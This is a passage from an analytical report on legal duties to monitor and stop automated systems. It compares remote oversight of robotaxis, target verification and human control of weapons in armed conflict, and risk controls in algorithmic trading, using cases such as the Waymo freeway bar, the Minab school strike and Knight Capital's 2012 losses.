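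If Britain adopts 10 seconds, some users will therefore be legally responsible for the driving before they fully understand the traffic. The Act partly allows for this. It requires a transition period long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it, and it judges the user by what a careful and competent driver could do "in the circumstances". A court could count the fact that the user had just looked up from a screen as one of those circumstances. If it instead compared the user with someone who had been watching the road, the immunity for inherited situations would protect users much less.

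A fixed minimum is easy to check and lets users expect the same from different cars, but manufacturers may treat it as sufficient even for a complicated junction. A sensible rule would keep 10 seconds as the minimum and require each manufacturer to test ordinary users during the activities it permits and show how long the slowest take to start driving competently.

However long people are given to respond, a few will miss the demand because they have fallen asleep or become ill. The car can then make a safe stop, so a missed demand need not cause a crash. This makes the duty more realistic than continuous watching. But stopping is safe only in the right place. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway at night creates the same hazard as the Honda in San Antonio.

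### Operators of cars with nobody in charge

A robotaxi may carry passengers or be empty, but it has no user-in-charge. Britain plans to license "no-user-in-charge operators" to oversee these journeys. Under the plan in the Department for Transport's call for evidence, the licensed organisation will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, including vehicle faults, limitations of the driving system, insecure loads and passengers in difficulty. It can hire contractors to do the work but keeps the legal responsibility.

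This is a broad duty, and the Department has not yet settled what it involves. It asked what operators need in order to detect problems adequately and how many vehicles one remote worker should support. It does believe that remote assistance, such as identifying an object or suggesting a path, should not be critical to safety, and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for the driving. That is sensible, because an assistant may have to understand an unfamiliar street through a camera, over a connection that may be slow or drop out.

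In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to require a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate a self-driving vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. For example, if a fallen branch blocks the lane, the vehicle might propose crossing a solid line, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The vehicle has to signal early enough for the supervisor to decide, and otherwise puts itself into a safe state. The supervisor must respond to signals but does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

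California's current rules, which the DMV adopted in April 2026, distinguish two remote jobs. In the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote driver steers or brakes in real time, while a remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal. Assistants need a driving licence and training for each type of request they handle, and must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop. The same staffing rules apply to cars in commercial service. The state accepts foreign licences, so assistants can work abroad. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, told the US Senate in February 2026 that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines.

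| | Who holds the duty | What they must notice | Limits on staffing or response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (planned) | The licensed operating organisation | Problems during the journey | Undecided |
| Germany | The technical supervisor, whom the vehicle's keeper must provide | Signals from the vehicle | No fixed ratio; the vehicle must signal early enough |
| California | The manufacturer | The vehicle's status, and calls from emergency officials | No fixed ratio; 30 seconds to answer emergency officials |

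The German duty is the narrowest and the easiest for one person to perform. The British duty covers more failures, including those the vehicle doesn't report, but it falls on an organisation, which can use software, maintenance records and passengers' complaints as well as people at screens. California also requires companies that test driverless cars to monitor each vehicle's status and communication link continuously, which a computer can do well. The California rule doesn't require anybody to watch the road through every car's cameras, which would bring back the problems of continuous watching.

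### Staffing and response times

Published staffing figures are scarce. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The companies may count different jobs, and cars that rarely need help require fewer assistants, so Waymo's lower staffing is not necessarily less safe.

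California sets no maximum number of vehicles for remote staff. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, an earlier draft of the rule would have required manufacturers to assess and describe their own maximum. The final rule requires them to describe how they decide how many assistants must be available. It also limits the working hours of people who drive heavy trucks remotely, but the California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit.

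A ratio of remote operators to cars that works on an ordinary day can be too low when many cars need help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself.

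Suppose 70 assistants serve 3,000 cars and each request takes one minute. If 30 cars ask for help at once, they all get it immediately, but if 1,500 ask at once, the last waits about 21 minutes. Hiring enough people to prevent that wait would leave nearly all of them idle most of the time, and research on vigilance suggests that idle people make poor monitors. It is better to design cars that can handle failed traffic signals or get out of the way without help. Waymo has since updated its software to deal better with power cuts.

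Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. Officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These duties are realistic because someone outside the company has already noticed the problem, and the company only has to keep enough trained staff available to answer. The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars themselves. A manufacturer describes its own response times for those requests in its safety case, the document in which it argues that its system is safe enough.

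### The Waymo freeway bar

On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

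On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Under the DMV's regulations, this means that severe injury is substantially likely unless the state restricts the operation before it finishes investigating, so nobody has to have been hurt. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

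Waymo's cars had already driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times in the spring, including six times in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct their software, and resumed freeway service later in the year.

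A remote team's best opportunity to notice the problem came before a car reached the closure. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes how cars in the spring incidents drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. An operating organisation can obtain lists of planned closures and keep its cars away from them. The lists will sometimes be wrong because work starts late or is cancelled, but then a few cars just take a longer route. Lists would not help with the patrol cars on Interstate 280, since police hold back traffic at short notice.

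Once a car was passing the signs and cones, a remote assistant had little chance of stopping it. Waymo's recall filing attributed the spring incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. If the software doesn't recognise a closure, the closure can't trigger a request for help. Even if the car sent a request, at 65 mph it would travel about 870 metres in 30 seconds. A duty to respond when called doesn't help with this kind of failure until someone raises the alarm.

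The caller could be a passenger. In the earlier incidents, at least one rider noticed that something was badly wrong and thought they were going to die. If a passenger called, a remote team could stop the car and divert those behind it. On Route 101, this could have kept the second and third cars out only if they were far enough behind the first.

The company had far more time to notice the pattern. More than two weeks passed between the Phoenix incidents and the seven in the Bay Area, long enough for engineers to review recordings and for managers to restrict freeway driving near roadworks. By November, after a pause and a recall, Waymo knew that its cars could enter closed work zones, but it had apparently missed that its corrections had not fully worked. In *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective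 actions". The November failure was therefore at least as much a failure of testing as of monitoring.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and it reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. The DMV's concern can be justified even if that figure is right, because a fleet that is safer than human drivers overall can still repeatedly endanger one group, in this case road workers, who have no say in whether it uses the freeway. Until April 2026 the DMV could only have suspended or revoked Waymo's permit. The new rules let it restrict the types of road Waymo uses, so Waymo could continue to carry passengers on city streets.

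To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV was right to make this a test of the cars, because a larger remote team would still have had to wait for a call, and nothing had triggered one.

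## The duty to verify targets and call off attacks: drone warfare

The law of war requires an armed force to check its target before attacking, because a strike on the wrong building can't be undone. Waymo, by contrast, could take its cars off the freeways and correct the software after they entered closed roads. The duty to check is in one respect easier than a driver's, because a drone crew knows when it is about to fire and can look for civilians first, while a driver doesn't know when a hazard will appear.

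### What Article 57 requires

The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or has special protection, as hospitals do, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

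The treaty doesn't specify who must call off an attack. The 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interpreted the rule as covering the people carrying out the attack. Its example was an airman who is ordered to fire on troops on a road but finds only children going to school.

The duty to verify requires a crew to seek out information, while the duty to cancel depends on what has become apparent. A crew that looked only at its intended target might therefore claim that it never saw a sign of civilians. Article 57 partly closes this gap by also requiring "constant care" to spare civilians. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that this obligation applies throughout planning and execution, not only when somebody approves the strike.

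When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Under that definition, more checking is feasible for staff officers who put a building on a target list months before a war, and can order new photographs of it, than for soldiers under fire, who may have seconds to decide.

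The treaty doesn't define "apparent" either. The word most naturally covers a sign that a reasonable person in the attacker's position would recognise, not one that investigators find by replaying a video. But a drone's pilot, the analysts watching its camera and the commander who authorises the strike may be on different continents, so a sign can be apparent to one and unknown to the others. The rule would be weak if an armed force could avoid it by leaving the information with somebody junior.

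Courts judge these decisions on the information available at the time. The principle goes back to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him. But the principle doesn't excuse commanders for failing to collect information. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets, and must direct their forces to identify targets using the technical means available.

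### States outside the Protocol

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel and India are also outside it. All three are still bound by customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes both the duty to verify targets and the duty to cancel attacks. It says a party must do "everything feasible" to cancel an attack, so the duty does not require recalling a missile that cannot be recalled.

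According to Just Security, the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believes the target is military. On the stricter view, hitting a school is unlawful whatever the attacker believed, and the belief affects only how much blame the attacker deserves. The two views differ less in practice than they seem to, because a belief is hardly reasonable if the attacker skipped a feasible check.

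### What a commander should have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders liable if they knew or "should have known" of the crimes (constructive knowledge) and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes a test that is harder to meet, which requires that the commander consciously disregarded clear information. The Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, not to military commanders.

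Even the easier test seldom applies to a missed detection, because a subordinate of the commander must first have committed a crime. The Statute's crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent. A crew that honestly mistakes a school for a barracks hasn't committed it, however careless they were, so the commander can't be held liable for it. An employer's vicarious liability has the same limit.

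Military discipline is a more realistic route. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence, and negligence is enough. The prosecution has to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it. But the article covers only service members, and the prosecution has to prove that a particular person failed in their duty. There may be no such person when information is lost between several offices.

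### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, a US Predator drone followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for more than three hours. A special forces team was on the ground some miles away, and its commander feared the convoy was coming to attack it. The drone's crew in Nevada and analysts in Florida watched the same video. Army helicopters then fired on the vehicles, which were carrying about 30 civilians. Counts of the dead range from 15 to 23.

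Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the US military, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The analysts had told the crew that they could see children. The crew disputed this, and later messages referred to adolescents instead. McHale found that the crew ignored or played down evidence that the convoy was not hostile. The vehicles had turned away from the special forces team by the time the helicopters fired, but some of those watching thought they were trying to go round it.

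In signal detection terms, the crew used two different criteria. It accepted vague shapes as rifles but wanted much clearer evidence before reporting a child. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to call out children than weapons. Someone who fears for the troops on the ground will tend to apply criteria like these, but Article 57 doesn't permit it. Under Article 52 of the same Protocol, attackers must presume that an object with a normally civilian use is civilian if they are in doubt, and Article 50 contains the same presumption for people.

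The duty was realistic here because there were hours to look, several people were looking, and some of them recognised what they saw. But the information did not reach the person who made the decision. The analysts typed their reports to the drone crew and did not speak to the ground commander, and McHale also blamed two command posts that should have analysed the reports and passed on their doubts. An armed force can fix that kind of failure fairly easily, for example by giving analysts a direct line to the commander and requiring the commander to hear any report of a child in the analyst's own words.

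### Kabul, 2021

The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a harder case. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces had intelligence that another attacker would use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours and fired a missile at it when it stopped in a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other people, seven of them children.

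Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the mistake to execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike, but Said considered this easy to miss in real time.

The child was visible in the video but probably not "apparent" in the sense that Article 57 requires. Two minutes is plenty of time to call off a strike once somebody has seen a child, but Said watched the recording knowing that children had died there, which made the child much easier to spot. The people watching live were looking for a bomber and had spent the day interpreting what they saw to fit that expectation. Journalists later concluded that the supposed explosives in the car were probably containers of water.

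If so, the better question is whether eight hours of surveillance amounted to verification. The team had a great deal of evidence, but nobody had the job of arguing that the driver was innocent. Said recommended adding people to strike teams to challenge the working theory. A challenger starts from the opposite assumption and will report a possible child on much less evidence. But challengers see the same grainy picture and may overlook the same things, and the team will soon stop listening to one who objects to every strike.

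Communication also mattered. CNN reported that the CIA warned of civilians in the area seconds before the missile hit, too late to help. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that nobody would face punishment. Said, the general who found that no law was broken, was outside the chain of command that ordered the strike, but his finding carries less weight because he belonged to the same armed forces.

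### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. The strike did not involve drones, so nobody was watching from above and deciding when to fire. Just Security counts at least 165 dead, while Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the toll at 150 to 175. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the strike the deadliest reported of the war.

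The evidence is much better on some points than on others.

| Question | What the evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired? | Fragments match the Tomahawk, which only the US is known to use in this war, and a preliminary US inquiry found American forces probably responsible | President Trump has said that he has seen nothing to convince him |
| Was the building a school? | Satellite images show that a fence had separated it from a naval base by 2016, and that it later had a playground and bright paint | Nothing of substance |
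| Why was it a target? | News reports of the inquiry blame a Defense Intelligence Agency label that still treated it as part of the base | Who should have corrected the label |
| Did AI contribute? | The US military used AI tools to help identify targets in the campaign | Whether they affected this target |

Officials at first thought it unlikely that an AI targeting tool had caused the error. But in September, Erfan relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review cited overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. The headline of Erfan's article was that the Pentagon "blames AI", but AI was only one of several factors those officials cited. The Pentagon hadn't published the review, although lawmakers had demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from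 probe of Iran school strike*).

The two accounts can both be right. A program can take an error from an old database and pass it on in a form that looks freshly checked, and automation bias makes people less likely to question it. Alternatively, AI may have mattered only by speeding up the attacks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* repeats reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. None of this shows that more careful use of AI would have saved the school.

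The argument that the attacker failed to verify the target doesn't depend on AI. The target was a fixed building that had been a school for about a decade, and anyone could have seen the change in commercial satellite images. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare one fixed site with a recent image. Checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or little more than a working week for ten analysts. This is feasible when planners have time to prepare an opening attack, but much less so if they leave it until the first day.

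*Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, relays another Bloomberg report that an American analyst identified the school in 2019. The analyst supposedly recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. The account is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources. If it is true, the failure resembles Uruzgan more than Kabul, because one person had noticed the mistake and the organisation had no way to use that information.

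The duty to cancel an attack is relevant to the later missiles. Just Security reports three impacts (Erfan mentions two missiles). After the first, it reports, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second then hit. Controllers can redirect recent versions of the Tomahawk in flight, but they would have needed to learn within minutes that the first one had hit a school. If the later missiles were already in flight and nobody was observing the target, the mistake could not have become apparent to anyone able to stop them. The planners chose that arrangement, so they needed to decide before the launch whether it was acceptable.

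Just Security considers a war crimes prosecution unlikely and a dereliction of duty charge more plausible, provided that investigators can trace the outdated label to a particular service member. A discouraging precedent is the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had misidentified partly because of an outdated map. The committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because another agency had given them wrong information. Each conclusion is reasonable on its own, but together they leave nobody responsible for the error.

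### Directive 3000.09

In all three cases, people chose the target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

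Such weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and attack radar transmitters, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Whether a person decides to attack can depend more on policy than on engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

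Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those targets.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person can assess the surroundings, decide to launch the weapon and then leave it to operate by itself. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

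Most of the checking happens before use. Senior officials must approve a weapon covered by the directive before formal development and again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September.

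The duty to review a weapon before fielding it is a duty to test it, and people are far better suited to testing than to watching a fast weapon choose its targets. But a review covers only the conditions somebody thought to test. A weapon that can distinguish tanks from lorries in a desert may do much worse in a town.

### The Senate's 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would put much of this into law. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require weapons to record how they select targets, allow human supervision, and give operators adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene or stop. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, while urging the military to "maximize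 uses" of autonomy elsewhere.

The committee's text largely follows a separate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would explicitly require the Secretary of Defense to design and deploy these systems so that human operators "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors" and can switch off a system that misbehaves. Placing this duty on the Secretary is sensible, because operators can't notice a failure that the equipment doesn't show.

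The same bill would also require personnel to monitor deployed AI-enabled weapons "consistently", which again raises the problems of continuous watching. However, the Secretary could use a weapon that nobody continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable for the purpose than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. Weapons that intercept incoming attacks under an operator's supervision would also be exempt, since a person can't approve each shot against a salvo of missiles.

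Neither text explains how much judgement is appropriate for a given weapon. Tsotniashvili, an expert interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026), said that putting the directive into law was necessary but insufficient, and wanted more specific rules to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". For example, a requirement that operators be able to switch a weapon off would be ceremonial if one person supervised 50 drones and each selected a target in two seconds.

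The bill stalled over an unrelated dispute. A Senate motion to start debating it failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the result to Democratic opposition to the handling of the Iran war. Republican leaders were still trying to bring the bill to the floor on 27 July (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The committee draft of the House bill, which Basumallik and colleagues compare with the Senate's, was less detailed. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and explain how it would identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each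 use of force.

### Limits set in advance

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Campaigners and the ICRC ask for "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers to speak of "appropriate" human judgement. Neither phrase has an agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that theirs was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that leads the talks, combines the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

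The draft is more useful than the phrase because it lists ways to achieve this. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack, how long it operates, the area it covers and how many attacks it can make by itself. The weapon shouldn't be able to change these limits significantly without human intervention, and it should be able to disable itself or be deactivated in time. The draft would also prohibit using a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

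These limits work even if nobody is watching. Suppose that a weapon sometimes mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, and that one such lorry appears per hour in every 100 square kilometres. The expected number of dangerous encounters is

rate × area × time.

A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours will encounter about ten of these lorries. One that searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour will encounter about one in every 50 missions. Limiting the area and time in this way reduces the danger 500-fold, which no realistic improvement in an operator's vigilance could do. Limiting the weapon to a single attack also prevents it from repeating the mistake.

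The calculation assumes that planners know roughly how many civilians are in the area, but they can be wrong, as they were in Minab. The draft also gives no figures for its limits, so a state could comply with generous ones. The type of target matters most. A warship is military by nature and will still be military when the weapon arrives, but a bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while they are aboard, and a weapon that recognises the bus can't detect when they get off. The December 2025 draft confined these weapons to military objects. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects that the July 2026 version dropped a restriction to objects that are military by nature, and calls for its return. It also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since a sensor may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

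### The November 2026 conference and the case for binding rules

The Convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. According to JURIST, the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and did not settle whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the outcome. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

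Russia argues that the law of war already governs these weapons, and the expert group's draft also states that the law fully applies to them. The United States favours voluntary norms. One argument for flexibility is that a ship defending itself against missiles and a drone searching a town need very different degrees of human involvement. Another is that rules may become outdated. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months later, and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries develop. A treaty would also be hard to enforce because the limits on a weapon's area or running time are mostly software settings that other states can't inspect.

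Supporters of a treaty reply that states wrote the existing law for people who make decisions about particular attacks. Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible, but a state that launches a weapon beyond the reach of its radios can say that cancelling the attack was not feasible. The article also requires care in choosing the weapon, but it sets no specific limit on how long or how far the weapon may roam. National policy is a weak substitute for a treaty, since the government that wrote it can waive it or rewrite it in 90 days.

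The case for binding limits is stronger than that for a binding promise of human control, because investigators can sometimes establish after a strike how far a weapon flew and how many targets it hit, but whether somebody's judgement was "appropriate" will always be arguable. A treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the states most likely to use these weapons, although it could still influence what other countries buy and sell.

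Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab. The Tomahawks flew to coordinates that people had approved, so they were not autonomous weapons under the draft's definition. The school needed a rule requiring somebody to check the age of the information on a fixed target before the target goes on a strike list, and requiring that a correction by one analyst reach everyone who plans attacks.

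## The duty to run alarms, limits and a stop control: algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least part of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. The software may create thousands of orders within seconds, so a trading firm can't check them weeks in advance, as military planners can with a fixed target. The law requires the firm to run automatic controls that detect bad orders. Its staff set up those controls, respond to the alarms and decide when to stop trading.

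Algorithmic trading is too fast for anyone to detect faults by watching. In August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, an American broker, produced about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. In May 2021, a software bug at Citigroup's London trading company generated about 600 orders a second in a single share. At that rate, someone who took 12 seconds to notice the problem and find the right button would have let through about 7,200 orders.

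The duty falls on the firm because the firm chooses the software, sets the limits and hires the staff. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, treats a firm as fully responsible for following the rules even if it uses another company's algorithm. A firm also can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order if a program has already decided the price or quantity.

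### RTS 6, from testing to the yearly review

The detailed rules are in a technical standard known as RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The main requirements below follow the current British text, *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets.

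Before a program goes live, the firm must test it away from the real market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm also sets limits in advance on how many securities the program trades and how many exchanges it uses, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on the positions it can build up.

The next controls act before each order leaves the firm. A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap the value and size of an order and the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange. An execution throttle switches the system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff switches it on again. The firm can override a block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

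During trading, the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, using systems that produce an alert within five seconds of the event. According to the recitals to the sister standard for exchanges, on EUR-Lex, alerts need to be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective. But at the rate of Knight's fault, about 7,400 trades would go through in five seconds. Even a timely alert can only shorten an accident of this kind, so preventing one requires a limit.

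After each trade, the firm must keep recalculating how much it stands to lose. It must also compare its own records with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, in real time if they supply real-time data. This comparison can reveal a fault that does not show in the firm's own records, much as a second navigation system could have revealed the *Royal Majesty*'s true position.

The kill function lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

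Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms, controls and compliance. It tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trade volumes of the past six months, and must correct any deficiencies it finds.

| Who | Main tasks under RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Software | Blocks orders that breach a limit, disables a strategy that repeats too often, raises alerts, calculates exposure |
| Trader in charge | Monitors the algorithm during and after trading, and acts on problems |
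| Independent risk staff | Monitor the same trading, challenge the trader, verify exceptions to blocks, write the yearly report |
| Senior managers | Designate who authorises new algorithms, approve the yearly report |

People still have to monitor trading, so some of the difficulties of continuous watching remain. But RTS 6 requires alarms to alert them, and it doesn't rely on people to stop an individual bad order in time.

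### The American Market Access Rule

The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges, whether or not they use algorithms. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out its main requirements. A firm's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and duplicate orders.

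RTS 6 lists particular controls and a deadline for alerts, while the American rule mostly specifies the result and lets the firm choose the means. The American rule also makes responsibility more personal by requiring the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Compliance with a list is easier to check, but a list is also easier than a general standard to satisfy with controls that exist but don't work. Under a general standard, a firm may learn that its controls were inadequate only after an accident.

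### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg.

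Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. In late July 2012 a technician installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling long after it had filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would have stopped none of them. Knight needed a limit on the combined size of its orders, or a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of its system had recorded that the customers'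 orders were complete, but did not send that information to the router.

The fault showed up in staff email well before it did any harm. From about 8:01 a.m., orders for early trading caused an internal system to email a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. A court could reasonably treat the firm as knowing what the emails contained, but any one recipient is harder to blame when nobody had the job of reading them.

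After the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool raised no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. It wasn't connected to the router, so breaching a limit did not block orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the account's limit had automatically blocked new orders, it could have taken effect within about a second.

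Instead, technology staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC faulted Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It was much easier to see that the router had to be disconnected than to work out why it had gone wrong, and a written rule could have required staff to disconnect it first.

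Knight lost more than $460 million. It paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

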